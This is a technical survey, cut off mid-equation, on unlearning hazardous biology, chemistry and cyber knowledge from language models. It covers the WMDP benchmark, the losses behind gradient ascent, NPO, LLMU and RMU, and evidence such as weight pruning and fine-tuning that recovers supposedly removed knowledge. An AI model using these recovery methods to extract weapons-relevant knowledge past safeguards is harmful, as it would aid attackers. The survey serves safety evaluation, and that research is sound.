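# Recovering hazardous knowledge from unlearned language models: prompting, white-box tests and the limits of gradient-based unlearning

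## What does it mean to unlearn hazardous knowledge?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input, so that the model loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea grew out of privacy law. People can demand that a company delete their data, and a company that has already trained a model on those data needs a way to comply without retraining it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also hold knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. More recently, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) recounts, researchers have turned to unlearning as a method that might remove this knowledge.

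Unlearning is attractive because a model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have, whatever the user types. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which supplied both the standard test and one of the leading methods, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that an unlearned model is therefore inherently safer than a model with safeguards around it, since an attacker who gets past the safeguards still cannot obtain the knowledge. That argument depends on the knowledge actually being gone. Training can also leave the knowledge in the model but prevent it from reaching the output, and the two cases look much the same from the outside.

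### Why the knowledge is there

A language model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining. A program feeds it text, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the model's weights to improve the prediction. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that developers do this with trillions of tokens crawled from the internet, which makes it nearly impossible to discard everything dangerous. The procedure treats a paper on virus genetics the same way as a cookery page. Encoding the content of either makes its next words easier to predict, so training adjusts the weights in that direction.

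Developers usually add a later stage of safety training that rewards the model for declining harmful requests. This training changes when the model uses its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes it as discouraging unwanted capabilities on common inputs while leaving the capabilities intact, so uncommon inputs can still draw them out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) lists several ways around a trained refusal, including further training on a few examples and jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak usually contains no virology, so any accurate virology in the model's answer must already have been in its weights.

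One could instead filter the dangerous text out before pretraining. For an existing model, that means sorting the whole corpus and repeating pretraining, which Deeb and Roger judged impractical. Unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with far less work.

### The model that never saw the data

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and wants to take out the influence of one part of it, $F$. Then $F$ is the forget set, and everything else, $R = D \setminus F$, is the retain set. One procedure certainly works: throw the model away and train a new one on $R$ alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make this retrained model the standard for everything else. Training involves chance (the order of the data, the starting weights), so retraining yields a distribution over possible models. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta)$ for that distribution. Unlearning is exact when

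$$\mathcal{L}(\text{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

in words, when nobody could tell the unlearned model from one that had never met $F$. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, and the usual demand is weaker: some distance between the two distributions must stay below a tolerance $\tau$. Yoon and colleagues allow that distance to compare either the weights or the behaviour, a choice that turns out to matter a good deal. In practice, as *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) sets out, most methods adjust the existing weights to minimise a sum of two terms, one for the forget set and one for the retain set.

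This definition fits privacy, where someone can point to the records that have to go, but it fits hazardous knowledge badly because no one can list which of several trillion tokens would help an attacker. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish a second definition, which concerns capabilities. The forget set is a curated sample of text that shows the unwanted capability, the retain set is a sample of what the model should keep, and neither has to be a subset of the training data. The ideal is a model they call an oracle, trained on the same pretraining data with all content directly related to the capability perfectly filtered out. Li and colleagues use this second definition. Their forget set for biology consists of research papers, and their retain set is a general collection of Wikipedia articles. They do not give the method the test questions because they want it to generalise from a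 sample to a whole field of knowledge.

The two ideals can conflict. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in a thousand web pages and one journal article. A model retrained without the article would still contain the fact, because it is in the web pages. An unlearned model that also retains the fact therefore meets the privacy definition, but the unlearning has done nothing for safety. Yoon and colleagues openly accept that a capability may remain if the retrained model would have it too, and they conclude that "unlearning" should mean only the deletion of a specified dataset. They would rather call work on hazardous knowledge "capability suppression".

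Most of the safety literature has kept the broader term, and the choice of label matters little. But renaming would not resolve the part of their complaint that someone has to decide what counts as hazardous. Forgetting how to make bombs might mean losing only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of general chemistry as well, and no fact about the training data determines which. That is a policy choice, made in building the forget set before any unlearning method runs.

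### WMDP and MMLU

Nobody has trained an oracle for large commercial-scale models, so researchers who work on them use test scores instead. Nearly all of them report scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. The consortium behind it included the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit), the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities. The published version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants in these fields wrote the questions, starting from threat models of how a language model might assist an attack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

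The test measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public test made of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its writers asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous part (a precursor), is closely related to it (a neighbour), or forms one piece of it (a component). They reasoned that a model without this knowledge is unlikely to have the dangerous knowledge either. Experts then removed questions they thought sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the set against United States export controls.

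Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They privately tested two models on these questions before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for more dangerous biology questions of the same format, but the check didn't cover other subjects.

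Every question offers four answers, A to D. The scoring program counts the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, rather than reading a written reply, so a model that would refuse in conversation still gets a score. Blind guessing earns 25% on average. Under a binomial distribution, 95% of guessing scores fall within about 2.4 points of that average on the 1,273 biology questions and within about 4.2 points on the 408 chemistry questions, so a small rise in chemistry is weaker evidence that the model is doing better than guessing than the same rise in biology.

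Most of the unlearning experiments use Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. It scored 64.4% on the biology questions when Łucki and colleagues tested it. Larger open models score higher. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, four of them scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on biology and between 64.6% and 76.5% on chemistry.

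Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the individual facts but lack the reasoning to combine them, and that multiple-choice tests have other weaknesses as measures of danger. They are more confident about low scores, from which they infer that the model likely lacks the knowledge. An experiment by Łucki and colleagues casts doubt on that inference. They trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the hazardous topics, without applying any unlearning method. Its biology score dropped to 27.9%, slightly lower than the 29.9% they measured for RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published alongside the benchmark. They then deleted the 2.4% of the refusing model's weights most responsible for the drop, and the score rose to 50.4%. Since deleting weights cannot teach a model biology, the model must have retained much of the knowledge even when it scored close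 to chance.

Wrecking a model would also lower its WMDP score, so researchers check for damage with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, including law and college biology. The goal is to bring the WMDP score close to 25% without lowering the MMLU score. Łucki and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B scored 58.1% on MMLU before RMU and 57.1% after it, so RMU appears to have done almost no damage.

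An average over 57 subjects can hide large drops in individual subjects, though. In one edition of their paper, Li and colleagues report results for an early version of their method, which lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy by only a point and a half. On MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory virology and not weapons, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy on computer security fell from 63% to 50%. Li and colleagues connect this with their choice of retain set, since general Wikipedia text contains little to indicate which virology knowledge should be kept. A steady MMLU score therefore shows that the model still works in general, but not that the method removed only the knowledge it was meant to remove.

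### Who can do what to the model

Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on who is looking for it, and with what tools.

| Position | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| A user who prompts (black-box access) | The text that the model returns; some services also return the probabilities of the next tokens | The prompt, and nothing else |
| A customer who fine-tunes through an API, the provider's programming interface | The outputs of the customised model, but not its weights | The training examples, and through them the weights, indirectly; the provider can still alter the model before serving it |
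| A holder of open or stolen weights (white-box access) | Every weight, and the model's internal activations while it runs | Everything: the weights, the activations, and any further training |

An activation is a number that the network computes on the way from input to output. A person with the weights can read and change activations while the network runs, which a chatbot user cannot do.

Letting customers fine-tune a model through its provider falls between letting them prompt it and giving them its weights. A customer who uploads training examples changes the model more deeply than any prompt could, but the provider still controls it. For this arrangement, Li and colleagues propose that the provider run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result. A provider can also keep two versions, serving the unlearned one to the public and the original to vetted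 virologists or security staff, who would otherwise lose a useful tool. The provider loses this control once it releases the weights, because it cannot apply further unlearning to other people's copies or take them back.

Li and colleagues designed their method, RMU, for models behind an API, and they report that fine-tuning restores the lost cybersecurity performance when an attacker has the weights. Łucki and colleagues assume full white-box access in their attacks, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond what Li and colleagues claim RMU can withstand. They assume it because strong models with open weights are now common, and because white-box access helps test whether the knowledge left the weights, even if no real attacker will ever have that access. A successful white-box attack is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot user could recover the knowledge, but much stronger evidence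 against a claim that the method erased anything.

### Hidden or removed

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target information in its outputs. These categories describe what a method is designed to do, and a method designed for removal may achieve only suppression. This is plausible because, as the survey *SoK* (2025) observes, true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may make the model less useful, and full erasure is hard to guarantee in any case.

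*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies unlearning in a network small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list of attributes into a shorter hidden vector and then reconstructs the list. The experimenters train it to stop reporting attribute B while still reporting the others, including A. Because the hidden vector is shorter than the list, attributes have to share space, and in one arrangement A and B lie in opposite directions along a single axis. Removing that axis would remove both, so turning down the output for B is presumably the easier way to keep A. A language model is very different from this toy network, but hazardous biology surely overlaps with ordinary biology somewhere in its weights, so training may similarly favor suppressing hazardous knowledge over removing it.

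One way to judge unlearning might be to compare the model's behaviour with that of the ideal model, the oracle. Lee and colleagues tested this under more favourable conditions than any real developer will have. They trained a small language model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs barely differed. Judged by its outputs on that text, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean.

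When they then trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle. The head start must have come from the bilingual model's original weights rather than from the copying, because a third model, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same when the forget set was multiplication and division. These models are tiny, and the skills are much broader than particular facts about pathogens, but the result suggests a weakness in any definition of unlearning that measures the distance between models by behaviour alone.

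Deeb and Roger propose a criterion based on a model's weights rather than its behaviour. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. In an imaginary second world, it was founded in 1949, all the books and web pages say so, and a developer trains a model there and runs the same unlearning procedure on it. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds may differ through accidents of training, but they should not differ in any predictable way. Someone given a set of weights from one of the worlds could not guess better than chance which world it came from. If the procedure only hides the fact, some trace of the year remains in the weights, and a good enough reading of them would find it.

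In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$, where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally likely years, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The mutual information is then one bit if the weights fully determine the year and zero if they contain no information about it. Removal can also be partial, which gives a value in between.

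Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the criterion makes sense only for facts that nobody could practically guess from other knowledge. For example, a model that knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the actual date would not change this. The restriction matters for hazardous knowledge because some of it can be inferred from ordinary science and some of it is skill. Deeb and Roger say that their evaluation does not cover capabilities such as coding, where it is hard to find separate pieces that give no clue to one another.

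Nobody can compute the quantity directly either, since there is only one world and usually one model. Researchers attack the model instead. If correct answers return after an attack that adds no relevant information, the weights must have held them. On this basis, Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed, for safety purposes, if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them with data that share little or no information with the target knowledge. This rule is demanding but appropriate, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

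A successful attack shows that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than removing it, but a failed attack may only show that the attacker tried the wrong method. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own test could miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network. They also grant that safety may not strictly require removal, because knowledge that is hard enough to reach may do no harm. A developer would then have to show that the knowledge is hard enough to reach, which is difficult when one can try only a sample of the possible attacks. Deeb and Roger point out that estimates of resistance to jailbreaks have tended to be too high for this reason.

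## How do gradient ascent and its variants work, and where do they break down?

All the methods in this section change a model's weights in the same way as ordinary training. A formula called a loss scores the model's behaviour on some text, and lower scores are better. The gradient of the loss measures how the score would change if each weight moved slightly. The training program takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The methods differ in their losses. Much of their failure can be explained by the shape of the forget term, which is the part of the loss that concerns the forget set.

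### Gradient ascent

In ordinary language-model training, the loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when $p = 1$, about 0.7 when $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. Gradient ascent uses the same quantity with the sign reversed. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. As before, $F$ is the forget set. The loss is then

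$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent trains the model only to make the forget text unlikely. The usual rationale, given by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is that the original training lowered the prediction error on the forget set, so raising that error should approximately undo the training. The approximation is loose because the original training started from random weights and mixed the forget text with trillions of other tokens. Gradient ascent starts from the finished model and uses only the forget text, so it won't necessarily retrace the path of the original training.

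In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent anyway, for practical reasons. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and it needs only examples of what the model should not produce. The second advantage is useful for hazardous knowledge, because a developer can collect virology papers far more easily than write out what a model ignorant of virology would say. Yao and colleagues also expected large models to have enough spare capacity to tolerate the disruption, though their own experiments give some reason to doubt that.

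### Why it has no stopping point

The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, $z$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so that the target token $t$ gets $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq t).$$

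Ordinary training pushes the target's logit up with strength $1 - p_t$, which shrinks as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes the same logit down with the same strength, so its push grows as the model forgets, from 0.01 at $p_t = 0.99$ to 0.5 at $p_t = 0.5$ and 0.999 at $p_t = 0.001$. It stays close to 1 as $p_t$ falls further.

The loss has no floor either. $\log p$ is about $-6.9$ at $p = 0.001$, $-23$ at $p = 10^{-10}$ and $-230$ at $p = 10^{-100}$. Every tenfold cut in the probability lowers the loss by the same 2.3, even long after the model has stopped producing the text.

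The second derivative partly explains the output of such models. As the target token loses probability, the other tokens gain it, and a descent step on this loss raises each rival's logit in proportion to the probability that rival already has. The loss does not depend on whether the probability goes to a plausible wrong answer or a run of blank spaces.

Gradient ascent also harms the model's performance on text outside the forget set, because each step changes the weights that produce everything it writes. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple classifier, where the gradient for an already forgotten example is approximately the input itself and does not shrink. For logistic regression with two classes, they prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of gradient ascent steps, and they call the outcome catastrophic collapse.

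They observed it in a language model using the benchmark from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning, 2024). It has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter trains a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data contained nothing about them, so it takes little compute to train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this retrained one. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05, where the test finds no clear difference, as meaningful forgetting.

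When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, after which forget quality fell sharply. On the larger tasks, forget quality never reached 0.05. It rises and then falls because too much unlearning also makes the model unlike the retrained model, which can still write normal sentences about an author absent from its training data. General performance fell towards zero as unlearning continued, and the model eventually produced gibberish.

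Zhang and colleagues note that people who use gradient ascent often have to stop training early, but that the right stopping point varies from case to case with no discernible pattern. On TOFU, an experimenter can at least tell when that point has passed by comparing the model with a retrained one, but a developer who wants to remove virology from a commercial model has no retrained model to compare with.

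In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, gradient ascent may have had no good stopping point. They applied it to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches of training text, the loss on those answers had passed 60, a very high value, but the model still answered harmful prompts harmfully. It stopped doing so only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it was also answering ordinary questions with nonsense. The loss was probably a poor guide because it measures the probability of one recorded wording of each answer. Even when that wording has become extremely unlikely, the model can still say much the same thing in other words.

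### Adding a term for what the model should keep

The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference does this with the loss

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_F + \lambda L_R,$$

where $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget set and the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. It rewards the model for making the forget text unlikely and the retain text likely.

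This does not remove the problem, because $L_R$ cannot fall below zero while $-L_F$ can fall without limit. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that further training raises the forget loss from 20 to 40 and the retain loss from 2 to 12. A model with a retain loss of 12 is ruined, since on average it gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 160,000. Yet the total loss has improved from $-18$ to $-28$. In practice the retain term counteracts the damage as it appears, but how well it does so depends on $\lambda$ and on the data. It was not enough in the TOFU experiments. On the 1% task, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient difference peaked at the sixth step, as plain gradient ascent did, and then also declined drastically.

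One variant replaces $L_R$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original model's predictions on the retain set and those of the model being unlearned. This trains the model to keep its original predictions instead of predicting the retain text itself. It supplies more information per token because it covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one that occurred. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) reports that retained abilities still deteriorate with this variant, as they do with gradient difference.

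LLMU, the method that Yao and colleagues proposed, uses the KL term and adds a third one:

$$L_{\text{LLMU}} = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{fgt}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{rdn}} + \epsilon_3 L_{\text{nor}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{fgt}} = -L_F$ is the gradient ascent loss, $L_{\text{rdn}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on forget prompts paired with random, irrelevant answers, and $L_{\text{nor}}$ is the KL divergence from the original model on normal text. The three $\epsilon$'s are weights. Minimizing the combined loss trains the model to avoid the unwanted answer, say something irrelevant instead, and otherwise behave as before. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) classes LLMU as a variant of gradient ascent, which seems right because LLMU's loss includes the unbounded term $L_{\text{fgt}}$ unchanged.

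LLMU was designed to stop harmful replies, even if nonsense replaced them, and it did this well. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the share of harmful replies fell from 54% to 1%. On harmful prompts not used in unlearning, it fell almost as far, from 51.5% to 3%. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model forgot the concept of harmful behaviour and not just individual examples, although a model that had learned to recognise harmful prompts would produce the same result.

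They describe such a shortcut themselves. If the forget data and the normal data differ a lot in format, the model can learn to choose its output from the format alone, without unlearning the concept. They therefore paired question-and-answer forget data with question-and-answer normal data. Work on hazardous biology often doesn't match formats this way. The usual forget set consists of research papers and the usual retain set of Wikipedia articles, which a model can easily tell apart.

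Li and colleagues tried LLMU on hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B. The WMDP biology score fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. On MT-Bench, which tests how well a model converses and follows instructions, the score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score, so the model became unusable before it lost much of its biology knowledge. Li and colleagues were comparing LLMU with their own method, and others have since used it to reach lower WMDP scores, though with drawbacks.

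### NPO: a push that weakens

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on pairs of replies in which a person has marked one as better. DPO raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. In unlearning there is only a bad reply, the forget text, so they dropped the other half of the formula. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of the text's current probability to its probability under the original model. The loss for one example is

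$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Like gradient ascent, it rewards the model for making the forget text less likely. Unlike gradient ascent, it has a floor. As $r$ approaches 0 the loss approaches 0, and it cannot go lower.

To get the gradient, write $r^\beta$ as $e^{\beta \log r}$, whose derivative is $\beta r^\beta \, \nabla_\theta \log r$. The original model is fixed, so $\nabla_\theta \log r = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

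$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The last factor is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. NPO multiplies it by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$, that depends on how much the model has already forgotten the example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight takes the following values.

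| Ratio $r$ of new to original probability | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten yet) | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.67 | 8.1 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.18 | 1.9 |

At $r = 0.001$, for instance, $r^{0.1}$ is about 0.50, so the weight is $2 \times 0.50 / 1.50$, or about 0.67. NPO starts as gradient ascent and then weakens. A larger $\beta$ makes it weaken sooner, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 the weight approaches 1 everywhere, which reduces NPO to gradient ascent.

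The probability of a whole passage, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a passage of 100 tokens, the ratio therefore reaches $10^{-10}$ when each token has become only about a fifth less likely. As a result, NPO can slow down on long texts well before any single word has become improbable.

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a logistic regression model away from its starting point in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas gradient ascent moves the same model in proportion to the number of steps itself. Because the model still moves, NPO delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. The theorem also assumes that the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another, an assumption that a collection of virology papers violates.

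The improvement on TOFU was large. When 5% of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 mark. At 10%, only NPO with an added retain loss passed it while largely preserving general performance. When asked about a forgotten author, this model wrote a fluent sentence with the wrong facts, much as a model never trained on that author might. Surprisingly, a heavier retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while the NPO term changes the specific facts.

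Hazardous knowledge is harder to unlearn than facts about invented people, partly because it spans a whole field. When Łucki and colleagues applied plain NPO to it in pilot runs, their models quickly collapsed, and they had to add a retain loss. The resulting model scored 29.5% on WMDP biology and 52.1% on MMLU, down from 58.1% on MMLU before unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, also added a retain loss, but their NPO model lost more general ability. It scored about 26% on WMDP biology and only 44% on MMLU. Their gradient difference models had similar MMLU scores, so NPO's weakening updates did not preserve more general ability in those experiments.

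Researchers were still trying to fix gradient ascent in late 2025, as the title of *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) indicates. That paper also describes FLAT, which needs no retain set and trains the model away from the original answer and towards a safe template reply, such as a refusal. This shifts probability from the original answer to a sensible reply, but it also makes unlearning much like refusal training, which unlearning was supposed to improve on.

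### RMU: changing the activations instead

RMU, the method from Li and colleagues, also trains by gradient descent, but its loss does not mention the model's output. It acts on the activations at one layer inside the network. Łucki and colleagues write it as

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

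Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ in the model being trained, and $M_0(t)$ is the same list in the original model. The vector $u$ has a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The first term trains the model to represent all hazardous text as the same meaningless vector, and the second trains it to keep its representations of other text unchanged.

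An earlier version of RMU tried to make the model represent a hazardous topic as a novice would. Li and colleagues compared the original model's activations when a prompt called it a novice at the topic with those when a prompt called it an expert. They then pushed the activations on forget text along the difference. RMU itself uses a random vector instead, so the later layers receive noise.

Both terms in RMU's loss are squared distances, so neither can go below zero, and the gradient of each shrinks as the activations approach their target. This gives RMU a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. That stopping point and the small number of layers RMU updates probably explain much of why it affects general performance only mildly.

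The same features limit what RMU can erase. In Zephyr-7B, RMU changes only layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32, so the other layers keep their original weights and any biology knowledge stored in them. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once the model detects a hazardous concept, its representations of all later tokens in the prompt become distorted.

### What the damage looks like

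*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) compared LLMU with RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, using two forget sets, the WMDP texts and a broad collection of Wikipedia articles on biology. For each combination, Doshi and Stickland made roughly ten training runs and looked for a version of the model that scored below 20% on the questions to be unlearned, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. The damage they report therefore remained despite an attempt to avoid it. For Zephyr-7B on WMDP, they used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published.

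The original Zephyr-7B had a perplexity of 7.90 on ordinary web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 7.90 means the model predicted each token about as well as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

| Model and forget set | Perplexity before | After LLMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Wikipedia biology | 7.90 | $2.13 \times 10^9$ | 10.3 |
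| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 7.90 | $3.03 \times 10^4$ | 8.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia biology | 13.6 | 2,870 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | 13.6 | 25.7 | 16.5 |

Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The LLMU model for WMDP has a perplexity close to that. The perplexity of the one for Wikipedia biology is tens of thousands of times higher, which a lack of knowledge alone cannot produce. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the actual next token is about 1 in 2 billion, so it must be concentrating probability on the wrong tokens.

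Yet Doshi and Stickland had selected this model because it could answer more than half of the MMLU questions. The two results are compatible because MMLU and perplexity measure different errors, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. A multiple-choice answer is correct as long as the right letter gets the highest probability of the options, while perplexity has no upper limit and rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to a token that appears in the text. Gradient ascent trains the model to do this on the forget text, and here the behaviour seems to have spread far beyond that text.

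When Llama 3 8B unlearned the WMDP texts with LLMU, its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 51.2%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 5.17. RMU was the better of the two methods for this model and these texts. But RMU did more damage than LLMU when the same model unlearned Wikipedia biology. Accuracy on the MMLU subjects outside biology fell from 64.1% to 54.6% with RMU and to 60.7% with LLMU.

The set-up may have made LLMU look worse. Doshi and Stickland left out the random-answer term, which suits question-and-answer data better than articles. They also found that, for both methods, results differed greatly between saved versions of the model from the same training run. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but these factors seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between a normal perplexity and one of 2 billion.

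### How a loss can fall while the knowledge stays

These methods can damage a model without removing the knowledge they target, because their losses don't measure what the weights contain. The losses for gradient ascent, gradient difference, LLMU and NPO depend on the weights only through the probabilities that the model gives to certain texts. Two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities for those texts get the same loss, even if one has lost a fact and the other still contains it but doesn't output it.

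If a model choosing among four answers gives the correct one a logit of 4 and the others 0, the correct answer has a probability of $e^4/(e^4 + 3)$, or about 95%. Training could lower this to 25% by erasing the computation that produced the 4, so that all the logits are 0. It could also reach 25% by adding a new computation that detects the topic and subtracts 4 from the correct answer's logit, which leaves the original computation in place. Any loss computed from these probabilities is the same in both cases, but in the second, disabling the subtraction restores the 95% probability.

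Training finds whichever of the two is closer. Gradient descent makes small moves from the starting weights, which hold the knowledge, so it may well reach a small correction near the output first. The retain term adds to this tendency. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* observes that both the ordinary retain loss and the KL version in effect keep the weights close to where they started.

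In one application, Yao and colleagues trained models to stop giving false answers to misleading questions. They expected this to generalise because the model did not have to learn any correct answers, only to classify which questions to respond to. That design is sensible for their purpose, but for hazardous knowledge, a model that has learned to classify questions is the failure that unlearning was meant to avoid.

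Gradient ascent can even leave evidence of the fact it is supposed to remove. A model that never learned when the World Health Organization was founded would give 1948 about the same probability as the neighbouring years, but gradient ascent keeps pushing 1948 down until it is far less likely than 1947 or 1949. Someone who sees that a model consistently gives one year a much lower probability can infer that this year is the right one, so in Deeb and Roger's terms, the weights still carry information about the answer. NPO's weaker push reduces this overshoot, but its loss also keeps falling below the level of a model that never learned the fact.

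Doshi and Stickland's results suggest that suppression does happen. They counted a failure to answer as an error, so scores could fall below the 25% expected from guessing. After LLMU, Zephyr-7B scored 18.5% on the WMDP biology questions, but it was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered, about the same as the original model. These percentages imply that it answered only about a quarter of the questions. Those may have been the least hazardous-looking ones, so it might not have done as well on the rest. Still, much of its low score came from unanswered questions rather than wrong answers. After RMU, the same model was right on only 39.1% of the questions it answered, which fits a method that scrambles the representation of the question.

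Łucki and colleagues suggest that training a model on its outputs alone may obscure knowledge instead of erasing it. The same argument applies to RMU, whose loss is computed from activations at one layer inside the model. Training can satisfy that loss by scrambling those activations while leaving every fact stored in later layers intact. Computing the loss inside the network changes where knowledge can be suppressed, but the loss still does not measure what the weights hold.

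### Does NPO leave the model in a sharp minimum?

Fan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation of why unlearning by NPO is easy to undo. Picture the forget term of the loss as a landscape with one position for every possible setting of the weights, where low ground means successful unlearning. NPO moves the model to low ground, and what matters next is how wide the low ground is. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the forget loss $L_f$ changes approximately to

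$$L_f(\theta + \delta) \approx L_f(\theta) + \nabla L_f(\theta)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

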